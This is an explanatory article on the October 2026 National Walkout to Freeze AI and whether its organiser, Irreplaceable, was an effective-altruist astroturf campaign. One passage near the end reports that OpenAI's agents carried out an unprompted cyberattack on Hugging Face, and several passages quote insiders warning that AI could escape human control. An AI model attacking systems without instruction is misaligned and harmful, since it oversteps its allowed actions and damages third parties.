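# The October 2026 student walkout against AI and its ties to effective altruism

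## What the October walkout was and why its origins were disputed

The National Walkout to Freeze AI was a protest against artificial intelligence held across the United States on Tuesday 20 October 2026. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a US advocacy group then less than two months old. Students walked out of class, and other activists joined them, to demand a "freeze", meaning a halt to AI development until the public has set rules for it. No freeze followed. Rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

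People were arguing about the walkout weeks before it happened. Critics held that Irreplaceable had grown out of effective altruism, a well-funded movement with a strong fear of AI, and that it was presenting a professional campaign as a student revolt. The organisers described the campaign as ordinary Americans taking their future back from a few technology executives. Much of the dispute depends on terms that both sides use loosely and on a 2022 financial scandal unrelated to students.

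### From the launch to the walkout

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August, according to *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026). KQED described its founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Phil Aroneanu, the executive director, co-founded the climate campaign 350.org and later worked at the American Civil Liberties Union and Climate United, according to the biography in Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026). The walkout was an early step in Irreplaceable's programme, which aims for binding federal rules on AI by January 2030, according to the group's *Our Plan*.

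The group was already hiring for October through *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, a notice that offered $2,000 a week to people who would recruit and coach student leaders, on contracts starting on 1 September. It wanted walkouts at more than 100 colleges two weeks before the midterm elections. The demand at that point was to "pause AI and bring it under public control", and the word "freeze" came later.

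The connection with effective altruism became public almost at once, first through the movement's own online forum. On 27 August, by Wise's dating, the forum carried *Meet the Fellows*, which announced 14 people who would spend ten weeks in San Francisco learning to explain AI risk on social media. One was a campaign strategist at Irreplaceable, a group that, according to the announcement, "originated from the Center for AI safety" (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. On 2 September the blog Pivot to AI published a guide to what it called fake anti-AI groups. The next day Protos, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, ran Wise's report that an anti-AI student "uprising" was hiring and that its organiser had close ties to effective altruism.

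In September the walkout became part of a much larger argument about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Within two weeks, several people at the leading AI companies had publicly warned that the technology might kill everyone or escape human control. The organisers collected their statements on the protest's web page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

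People giving such warnings then faced a backlash. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog, Eastman (2026) mocked earlier protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. Other critics accused AI safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups were spreading that accusation, though he granted that well-funded groups were also pushing the message about AI risk. On 15 October the blogger Scott Alexander answered another theory, that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products or to win favourable regulation. These theories blame different groups, and several contradict each other. Evidence for one, such as a company's interest in regulation, does little to show that effective altruists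 ran a student protest.

Two days before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) presented it as planned by local students. On the day, crowds were small at the sites where reporters counted them. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. High school pupils also took part. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026), published in November, used a photograph of pupils from LaGuardia High School rallying outside Lincoln Center in New York.

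### Effective altruism and the fall of FTX

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its philosophical root is Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything of comparable importance, ought to do it. Around 2010, a group at Oxford centred on the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill added that donors who care about results should compare charities and choose those that do the most good per dollar, because charities differ enormously in what they achieve with the same sum. Early effective altruists pledged a tenth of their income and gave much of it to cheap measures against disease. Bed nets against malaria were the standard example, because the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that they save a life for a few thousand dollars.

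The same method led part of the movement to AI. Effective altruists rank problems by how many lives they affect, how little attention they already get, and how much an extra dollar or worker can change. Some of them then began to count future people too. If a trillion people could live in the centuries ahead should humanity survive, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives on this arithmetic, more than any malaria charity can save. That puts existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future, at the top of the list. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, far above his figures for nuclear war or climate change. Few people were working on the problem then, which made it rank even higher.

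Critics object that such probabilities are guesses, and that a guess multiplied by a trillion can justify almost anything. Many effective altruists never made the move and still work on global health or the treatment of farm animals. People can also fear AI without accepting the arithmetic, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Alexander has long sympathised with the movement, but the survey does show that fear of extinction is a poor test of who belongs to it.

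The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor to work on AI risk, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of this money has gone to research and training researchers, and some people in the field have complained that advocacy gets too little. Some funding does go to public communication. BlueDot's *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* lists past grants for a journalism fellowship, from Tallinn's fund, and for videos and illustrated explainers, from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker. The movement's main website has also advertised *The Frame Fellowship*, the San Francisco programme that admitted Irreplaceable's strategist,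 as a fully funded opportunity for storytellers.

Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly another donor on this scale. He had met MacAskill as a student and taken up "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by making a fortune and donating it. He founded the crypto exchange FTX, became a billionaire before he was thirty, and in February 2022 launched the FTX Future Fund, which gave heavily to work on AI and other threats to humanity's future. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay. Billions of dollars of their money had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same week. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

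The collapse of FTX hurt effective altruism's reputation as well as its funding. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known success, and its leaders had praised him in public. Some of his gifts had come out of customers' deposits, and Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several of the movement's organisations, agreed to return what it had received from FTX. Worse, the crime seemed to confirm an old suspicion that people who judge actions by their consequences will end up excusing fraud in a good cause. MacAskill and others condemned the fraud and pointed out that they had long warned against that reasoning, but the association persisted. Wise's article on Irreplaceable, a group formed nearly four years after FTX failed, ran under an illustration of Gary Wang, an FTX founder who testified at the trial. The association explains why a link to effective altruism could serve as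 an accusation in itself, but it is not evidence of who paid for the walkout.

### The Center for AI Safety

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in San Francisco in 2022. It publishes technical research, lends computing power to other safety researchers and runs courses for newcomers to the field. It also tries to reach a wider public. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a co-founder of the Frame Fellowship recalls running campaigns with CAIS and similar groups, and says one campaign reached more than 2.5 million views through five online creators.

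CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023. The signatories agreed that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy proposal or call to stop building AI, which is partly why company leaders could sign it. A year later CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill, which, like the statement, stopped well short of a freeze.

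Effective altruist donors paid for much of CAIS's early work. Open Philanthropy gave it several million dollars, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later sought records of a further $6.5 million that CAIS had received from FTX in 2022. It is less clear whether this funding history links a separate group, led by climate campaigners, to effective altruism.

### What counts as astroturfing

The charge against the walkout was "astroturfing", after AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*, trace the word to 1985, when Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, received a flood of letters against a planned rise in alcohol taxes and supposedly remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf. They are not sure the story is accurate, and note that it leaves open whether the drinks lobby wrote the letters itself or got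 real citizens to sign them. The word has since come to mean strategies that "obscure the sponsors of mobilizations while claiming to originate from the public".

Employing paid staff does not make a campaign astroturfing. Trade unions, churches and environmental groups all pay organisers, and a group that advertises its wages online is not hiding them. Undisclosed donors are a more serious complaint, because supporters cannot judge whose interests a campaign serves. But US law lets many advocacy groups keep their donors' names private, and groups across the political spectrum do so while campaigning under their own names. Concealed sponsorship, in which an outside body pays for or directs a campaign and hides its role, comes closest to astroturfing. Even that can happen without astroturfing, as when a company secretly funds a scientific study and no one claims that the study has grassroots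 support.

A campaign is grassroots if the people who take part started and sustain it, but one that isn't grassroots is not necessarily astroturf. When a national organisation openly recruits students to a protest it has designed, the protest is neither. Much of the argument over Irreplaceable leaves out this middle case, although many American protests start this way.

The 2017 fight over net neutrality involved actual astroturfing. The US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The Contrarian's *I typed block the merger AI revised* recounts that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. New York's attorney general later traced about 8.5 million of the fakes to a campaign funded by the broadband industry, in which contractors submitted comments under the names of people who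 had never agreed to them. (A single college student generated most of the fakes on the other side.) The campaign hid both the industry's role and the lack of real citizens behind the comments, and an investigator could establish both by asking the people named.

### A public already uneasy about AI

By the autumn of 2026, Americans had reasons to be angry about AI without any hidden sponsor's encouragement. Mickle (2026), in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, found local campaigns led by an evangelical pastor in Texas, a musician in Idaho, and a pair of Indiana farmers who feared that a data centre 300 yards from their home would drain the aquifers. Electricity bills were the main worry among the large majority who did not want a data centre in their own community, The Nation (2026) reported. Young people also had a grievance about the job market. Stanford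 economists found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had dropped 16 per cent in little more than a year. Garrison Lovely, who cited the figure in Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), had been billed to speak alongside Aroneanu at an Irreplaceable event the week before, but the finding is the economists' own and is based on payroll records. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, described a turn to violence as early as April. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, in remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August. Then came the September warnings about extinction, some from people building the systems. Students therefore had several reasons to walk out that had nothing to do with effective altruism, but those reasons do not explain who organised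 the walkout.

The two sides disagree about how close Irreplaceable's ties to effective altruism were, whether students took part voluntarily, and whose demand the freeze was. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, since a group with close ties to effective altruism could still have drawn willing students, and those students could have marched behind a demand that someone else had written.

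## The organisers' case for a mass movement

Irreplaceable's case for a mass movement depends on anger about AI that the group does not claim to have started. It argues that people were already complaining about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and harm to children, but separately and to different officials, so the companies could ignore them. "Big AI is betting that our anger stays fragmented and our action contained," Irreplaceable writes in its plan. The group wants to bring people with these complaints into one movement large enough to make Congress pass a law.

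### Why go national

There is good evidence for the first half of this claim. Before Irreplaceable launched, nearly 200 activists, Republicans as well as Democrats, had gathered in Virginia to share their fears about AI and its data centres, according to *The People vs. AI* in TIME (Chow and Booth, 2026). *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) described a Signal chat for people fighting data centres in different parts of the country. Climate campaigner Saul Levin had started it more than a year earlier, and it had about 350 members by June 2026.

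A chat group lets people in Virginia and Nevada swap tactics, but their targets are still local. If a county board refuses a building permit, the developer can apply in the next county. County boards also have no authority over how powerful a system OpenAI or Anthropic trains, or over whether an employer in another state replaces its staff with one. If people fear those things, winning every local fight would still leave most of the problem unsolved. This is probably the best reason for a national campaign, and it holds regardless of who runs the campaign.

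The second half of the case is that AI companies are better organised than the public. In its careers notice, Irreplaceable blames a few companies that can afford to lobby heavily and have "incentives to race ahead". The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in 1965. A few firms that each stand to gain billions from a policy will pay to influence it, while millions of people who each lose a little will mostly do nothing, because one person's effort changes almost nothing. On this view, a scattered majority needs someone to fund a paid staff before it can act, so Irreplaceable should not be faulted for employing one.

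The racing problem points to federal law for a different reason. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so even a worried chief executive has a motive to carry on. A rule that binds every American company removes that motive, at least within the country. (It does nothing about Chinese developers, and Irreplaceable's plan has no international part.)

The organisers relied on people inside the industry to argue that the danger is real. On its walkout page, Irreplaceable quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether safety methods hold up, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Leo Gao, a researcher with five years at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone" and that "we need to slow down". Such statements are more persuasive from an AI company's own staff than from a campaigner because they are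 awkward for the company.

Irreplaceable goes further than its evidence when it says on its homepage that tech executives admit to building a "doomsday machine" and "don't care, as long as the money keeps coming". The chief executives quoted on its walkout page expressed nearly the opposite view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing control of the future to AI. Readers may doubt their sincerity, but neither man said he didn't care.

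### A say, a stake and a slowdown

Irreplaceable sums up its aims in three phrases. "A say" means that ordinary Americans, not companies, decide how and where AI is used. "A stake" means an economy that works for everyone, where the gains do not all go to "Big AI and its executives". Irreplaceable defines "a slowdown" as preventing "the development of AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet".

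Taken literally, that definition would leave most AI alone. Software that schedules hospital shifts or writes advertising copy poses no existential risk, yet it may well put someone out of work. A nurse worried about staffing would get little from the slowdown and would have to look to the say and the stake for help. Someone who mainly fears extinction would care most about the slowdown. The careers notice is more explicit that the target is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On its homepage, the group looks forward to AI that speeds up science and expands human creativity, so it is not against the technology as such. The walkout's demand for a freeze was much broader.

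The three aims are united by the claim that a handful of executives are making decisions that belong to everyone. If the same few companies are raising electricity bills, threatening jobs and taking risks with human survival, it makes sense for the people harmed in each way to join forces. But the remedies have little in common. Congress could pass rules on children's chatbots, or a tax on AI profits, without addressing the training of superintelligence. The organisers seem to have anticipated this, because they want politicians to endorse all three aims together.

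The aims also give little policy detail. Irreplaceable has not specified on its website whether a stake would come through taxes, public ownership or job protection, or which authority would decide that a system is too dangerous to build. Its plan leaves the shared federal agenda to a coalition that does not exist yet. That order is defensible for a group that wants its supporters to decide the rules, but it makes it hard to judge, in 2026, what people who joined were agreeing to support.

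### From base-building to law

The plan runs to 1 January 2030, with one task for each year. In 2026 the group plans to build a base by drawing on people's existing grievances to bring "millions of people into the fight". In 2027 it would convene workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, along with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations, to write the federal agenda. For the 2028 presidential election, Irreplaceable wants "every single politician" who hopes for the movement's support to endorse the say, the stake and the slowdown.

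In 2029 the movement would press a new President and Congress to act within their first hundred days, a period that ends on 30 April. It would back members of Congress who help, while those who side with the companies would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Binding rules would then be enacted by 1 January 2030, including "a legal wall" against AI that puts humans and the planet at risk.

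The timetable implies that the group expects little from Washington before 2029. Hill Heat's listing for a September event with Aroneanu also advertised a discussion of serious policy "on a 2029 horizon". The timetable is realistic about American politics, but it fits badly with the warnings on the walkout page. If AI might kill everyone within a decade, and the people building it want to slow down now, three years is a long time to wait for a law. The walkout also demanded an immediate halt, although the plan sets aside that year for recruitment.

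Both can make sense if the organisers saw the walkout mainly as a way to recruit. A demand for a halt gives people a reason to turn up, and those who turn up can be asked to do more. The website works the same way. Visitors to the walkout page could sign a petition, and anyone who signs up for texts on the homepage agrees to receive "voter contact, donation asks, and informational messages". By that measure the walkout could succeed without achieving a freeze, if enough people left their details and came back.

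A bigger weakness of the plan is that it depends on the 2028 election. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone, so a lasting law would need support from both. In 2022, for example, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without a single Republican vote, and in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it. The Virginia activists came from both parties, but Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates and progressive groups use, and most of its partners come from the left.

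The 2027 coalition also has a recent, discouraging precedent in the Green New Deal Network. The network brought together climate, labour and social justice organisations, much as Irreplaceable hopes to do, and closed on 31 December 2025. Yoder attributes its faster end to the political mood that returned Donald Trump to office, with the public more concerned about the cost of living. Levin went from being the network's director of campaigns and politics to fighting data centres. AI may be easier to organise around than climate was, since a data centre can raise this year's electricity bill, but the network's closure shows how quickly a broad coalition can lose its purpose after a change of government.

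### Leaders and methods from the climate movement

Like Levin, leaders of Irreplaceable moved from climate activism to AI. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, helped found 350.org, and he works with veterans of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Jeremy Ornstein, who led the walkout rally in San Francisco, is an Irreplaceable organiser and also held a post at the Center for AI Safety. KQED reported that Irreplaceable's founders included civil rights and union leaders, but did not name them.

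In August, The Atlantic ran an article headlined "The AI Backlash Gets Professional". "Professional" is a fair description of the group, which had an executive director, job advertisements and a multi-year plan before it had held a national protest. Professional organisers know how to turn a mood into an event on a fixed date. But the campaign can also come to depend on them, with volunteers carrying out decisions staff have already made.

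350.org's best-known method was the distributed day of action. A small central staff picks a date and a message, puts a map online, and invites anyone to host an event. In October 2009 the group counted about 5,200 events in 181 countries on a single day, far more than its own staff could have run. The walkout followed the same pattern, with the date and slogan set before the local events. On 14 October, with less than a week to go, Irreplaceable was telling supporters that "sites are being confirmed now". Two days later its page listed 22 sites, 19 of them colleges, each with the note "Details coming soon", and offered a form for anyone who wanted to host another. This approach costs little and spreads fast, but a site on the map may draw a crowd or only one volunteer.

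The idea of using protest to set terms for politicians came from Sunrise. In November 2018, its members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, soon to be Speaker of the House, and demanded a rapid end to fossil fuels, according to Portside. The sit-in turned the Green New Deal, then a little-known proposal, into a test for Democratic candidates. The group also says in *We’re a movement of young people fighting to stop the climate crisis* that it got thousands of politicians to pledge to refuse fossil fuel money. Irreplaceable's task for 2028 is nearly the same. However, a candidate can endorse "a stake" without promising anything specific, while a pledge to refuse fossil fuel money is easy to check.

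The organisers also borrowed from outside the climate movement. On the walkout page, Irreplaceable invoked the campaign for a nuclear freeze, which brought about a million people to Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982. It wrote that experts called the idea naive and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The word "freeze" is appealing because anyone can understand the demand without knowing how a warhead or a language model works. But the comparison omits that the superpowers never adopted the freeze, and that President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, and historians still argue over how to divide the credit between the protesters and Mikhail Gorbachev. Irreplaceable also told its supporters that "they walked out in 1982", but the Central Park rally was on a Saturday, when schools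 were closed.

A walkout requires more of people than a weekend march does, which is part of its attraction for organisers. Free America's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, written for an earlier walkout campaign, calls the tactic "a collective escalation—and a test". It says that marches show how many people care, while a walkout shows whether people will act together in workplaces and classrooms and gives them practice for "bigger fights ahead". A group in the first year of a long plan would benefit from knowing whether people will act together in this way.

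It is less clear why the organisers started with students. The five-year plan does not mention them, though its 2027 coalition runs from nurses to faith leaders. The most likely reasons are practical. Students risk far less by leaving a lecture than workers do by leaving a shift, and a campus has thousands of people within walking distance of one another. The school climate strikes that Greta Thunberg began in 2018 had also shown what students could do, bringing millions of people onto the streets a year later. Several of the walkout's partners already had members on campuses. The group was advertising for people to recruit student leaders before the autumn term had properly begun, so it had settled on students early.

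### Who the partners were

By 16 October the walkout page listed 22 organisations under "In partnership with", up from 18 two days earlier. The table sorts them by the cause each is mainly known for, though some could go in more than one row. Sunrise, for example, is as much a youth group as a climate group.

| Origin | Partners on 16 October |
|---|---|
| Labour | National Nurses United |
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch, Campus Climate Network |
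| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Blue Future, Voters of Tomorrow, Generation Common Good |
| Civil rights, women's and community organising | Women's March, UltraViolet, 18 Million Rising, Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, Schools Drop ICE |
| Consumer advocacy | Public Citizen |
| AI risk | Evitable, Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race |
| Hard to class | Everyday People, Center for Organizing |

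Only three of the 22 partners clearly come from the world of AI risk. Most of the rest had their own members and causes long before Irreplaceable existed, so it would be odd to treat them as a disguise for effective altruism. Public Citizen dates from 1971, and National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, has campaigned for years against hospitals using AI to replace nurses' judgement. Some partners were also working on AI independently that autumn. Hill Heat's calendar for 24 September lists Public Citizen helping to launch a set of policy tools for communities facing data centres, and Climate Defenders holding an "Unplug AI" protest against a gas plant in Brooklyn.

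The list has gaps that matter for the organisers' claims. National Nurses United is the only union on it, although KQED described leaders of several national unions as founders and the plan relies heavily on labour. It includes no teachers' union, church or conservative group. In October 2026 the partnership was mostly an alliance of progressive organisations, some of them used to working together. However, Irreplaceable had scheduled its coalition-building for 2027, so it would be unfair to expect the whole coalition in its second month.

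The climate endorsements in particular are not independent. Many of Sunrise's founders had worked for other environmental groups, including 350.org, which also gave Sunrise money, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sunrise Movement*, a profile from a conservative think tank that tracks the funding of left-wing causes. Aroneanu, a co-founder of 350.org, was asking for help from a group that 350.org had helped to grow. Sunrise was also looking to broaden its work by then. *Climate group broadens its scope* (Bravender, 2025) reported that it had decided to take on the Trump administration more generally, promising to resist by "refusing to cooperate with the status quo". A national walkout suited that strategy whether or not Sunrise's members had strong views on superintelligence.

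The AI-risk groups also have ties of this kind. Jon Warnow, another co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became executive director of Humans in Control on 10 August, less than three weeks before Irreplaceable launched. Two 350.org veterans were then running new AI organisations, one of which went on to back the other's protest. People in AI safety who wanted mass support had evidently sought out climate organisers because they had experience of building it.

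Joining a partner list is a small commitment, but it shows that an organisation was willing to put its name beside the words "Freeze AI Now" two weeks before an election, which a cautious one would not do lightly. Irreplaceable published the names without explaining what partnership involved, so the list does not show that any partner gave money, brought anyone to a rally or helped write the demand. It also does not show who started or paid for the campaign, since a group with a hidden sponsor could attract sincere partners too.

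At least one AI-risk group took an active part in the San Francisco rally, where KQED photographed Max Blair of Stop the AI Race speaking outside OpenAI's office. The protesters' signs covered a wider range of concerns, and one read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The rally combined the two concerns that Irreplaceable wanted to bring together, although a single small rally cannot establish how the coalition worked elsewhere.

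### No public answer to the charge of astroturfing

Irreplaceable appears to have made no public reply to the charge of astroturfing. Johnston's September article came closest to a defence from a sympathetic writer, but it was a general defence of people who warn about AI. Even if the industry is secretly feeding the backlash against them, that would not show that their own campaigning is open.

Wise called the campaign "ostensibly grassroots", but the group's own writing suggests how it might reply. Wise went on to quote Irreplaceable as saying that what was missing was "coordinated action that forces the government to respond". The five-year plan openly describes that coordination, including the movement the staff intend to build and the order in which they will build it.

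The homepage is harder to defend than the plan, which is open about the need to build a base. On the homepage, Irreplaceable writes "We are everyday Americans", and a banner describes "a people-powered movement" as if it already existed. In late August the people behind those words were mostly experienced campaigners who hoped to recruit everyday Americans. Advocacy groups routinely write like this, and few readers will have thought that a site with a careers page had arisen spontaneously, but the wording left the group open to criticism.

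## The critics' case that the campaign was not grassroots

The critics' case is mainly about the people who designed the walkout, so they can accept that the students who took part were sincere. Effective altruists had money and feared that AI could cause human extinction, and many of them wanted to slow its development. The public was angry about AI mostly for other reasons. Critics say people from the effective altruism movement hired professionals to speak for that anger, directed it towards the slowdown they already wanted, and did not disclose who was paying.

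Effective altruist funders and AI safety groups had money to spend. Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI, according to *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political committees favouring AI safety had also become a major source of election money by mid-October. Their industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million but declared no new donations for the previous quarter. The money on the safety side makes it harder to accept Irreplaceable's picture of rich companies facing a public with no resources, though a movement's wealth is not evidence that it paid for a particular protest.

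People in AI safety had also talked openly about taking up ordinary grievances. Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field had long worried that attention to "normie concerns" would push extinction out of legislation, and argues that fears about jobs and surveillance are connected to the fear of losing control of AI. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a gathering in Berkeley linked to the Frame Fellowship, the programme that later admitted Irreplaceable's strategist. People who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change were there to get advice on warning their viewers about rogue AI. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the fellowship's co-founder says the aim is to win trust beyond the "AI safety and EA bubble".

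*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a sensible distinction. It expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Irreplaceable's advertising fits that complaint only in part. For a September event listed by Hill Heat, the group blamed "a handful of Silicon Valley billionaires" for AI's environmental and labour troubles, and mentioned existential risk only when describing a guest's book. A reader could fairly ask whether a billionaire was paying for the campaign. But Irreplaceable also collected warnings of extinction on its walkout page, so it was not hiding that fear from students. And Phil Aroneanu had campaigned on climate and democracy for two decades, so he hardly needed to adopt other people's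 anger about the environment.

### The Protos report, claim by claim

The secrecy about money is the most serious part of the case and one of the better documented parts of Wise's article for Protos. The article is only a few hundred words long, and the evidence for its claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Irreplaceable pays organisers $2,000 a week to arrange walkouts at more than 100 colleges | Document: the group's job notice |
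| It wants AI paused and under public control | The group's own campaign, though Wise gives no link |
| Its privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but no donors | Document: the page itself |
| It originated from CAIS | Document: a post by a fellowship's founder on the effective altruism forum |
| Its strategist Jeremy Ornstein also works at CAIS | Another outlet: The Atlantic, along with a LinkedIn profile |
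| It launched on 28 August with veterans of Sunrise and 350.org | Another outlet: The Atlantic |
| The campaign is astroturfing | Another outlet: the blog Pivot to AI |
| Effective altruists fund CAIS | No source given |
| The regulations it seeks could benefit "the effective altruism agenda" | Inference |
| A pause would let effective altruists recommend further policy | Inference |

The names of the two funds suggest a common American arrangement, in which a charity pays for public education and a sister organisation does the lobbying. Irreplaceable was probably not legally required to name its donors, but it could have named them voluntarily. Wise writes that the public can only guess who is funding the group, and he does not name anyone.

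The claim about CAIS is hard to dismiss as a smear because it comes from the fellowship's founder, who is friendly to both organisations. But the founder was writing a short profile of a new recruit, and "originated from" could mean that CAIS created the group, that it lent the group staff, or only that the idea came up there.

The two inferences are much weaker. Wise infers from the demand for a pause under public control that effective altruists would then recommend further policy, but he doesn't say how they would get that role. Nor did they need a pause to recommend policy, since CAIS's lobbying arm had co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, while AI development continued at full speed. The inference would be stronger if Irreplaceable's plan gave effective altruist organisations a part in writing the rules, but the plan assigns that work to a coalition of workers, parents, teachers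 and others. In politics, whoever employs a coalition's staff can end up drafting its proposals, but Wise offers no evidence that this was happening here. He also claims in a subheading that effective altruists "want you to vote for AI regulators", but nothing in the text below it concerns a vote or a candidate.

Protos, which mainly covers crypto, filed the story under crypto, FTX and politics. Wise links to two older reports about Effective Ventures, the charity that returned its FTX money, and names Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, but connects none of them to Irreplaceable. The FTX affair is a fair reason to ask about donors, but it doesn't show who the donors were in 2026. The article includes no comment from Irreplaceable or CAIS, so it gives only one side's account of the relationship.

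### Critics who think AI is oversold

Wise took the word "astroturfing" from Pivot to AI, a blog by David Gerard, a longtime critic of crypto who regards the AI boom as a bubble. Wise repeats the blog's verdict on Irreplaceable without giving its reasons, so in his article the verdict is only an opinion and adds no evidence about who paid.

Gerard's blog belongs to a tradition of critics who are hostile to AI companies and want them held to account. These critics think that talk of extinction flatters the companies by making their products sound almost infinitely powerful, and distracts from the harm those products already do. They have a particular reason to dislike a campaign that comes out of effective altruism, because in their view it may recruit people who are angry about real harms to work against an imaginary one.

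*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes the argument through a comic analogy. Faine Greenwood imagines a world in which nobody paid aviation experts to study drones hitting passenger jets. The money went to new graduates and bloggers who worried that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs, fly drones into people and wipe out all life. In reality, people who knew about aircraft ran the slow, boring process that produced rules for drones, and Greenwood wants the same for AI.

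The joke works only if a dangerous loss of control over AI is about as likely as a dog with thumbs. That was harder to argue in September 2026 than a year earlier, because OpenAI's agents had by then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person telling them to, as Garrison Lovely recalled in his newsletter Obsolete. An attack on one company is far less serious than extinction, but an ordinary regulator would also want to study that kind of accident.

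AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, makes a more moderate case in its *Position Paper*. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets so much attention that governments neglect the capable models already in use. This criticism applies better to CAIS's one-sentence statement of 2023, which was only about extinction, than to Irreplaceable. Two of Irreplaceable's three aims, the say and the stake, concern who controls AI today and who gains from it.

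Alexander has given the best reply to the charge of hype. He points out that in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei was debating how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity, and he had no job in technology at the time. Alexander also cites a survey of AI researchers in which 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority, and most of them had no company to promote. Others risked their own money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put $2 million of his shares at risk.

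This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere. It is a weaker answer to the charge of distraction, because sincere people can also draw attention away from other subjects. The Transformer essay answers that charge better, since it urges AI safety groups to work on jobs and surveillance as well. But following that advice also makes the groups look as if they are using other people's anger for their own cause.

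### Critics who oppose a slowdown

The other camp thinks AI is valuable and wants the government to leave it mostly alone. Its members trace the money behind warnings about AI in order to discredit the case for regulation. A year before the walkout, the investor David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was already arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a small circle of donors that includes Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

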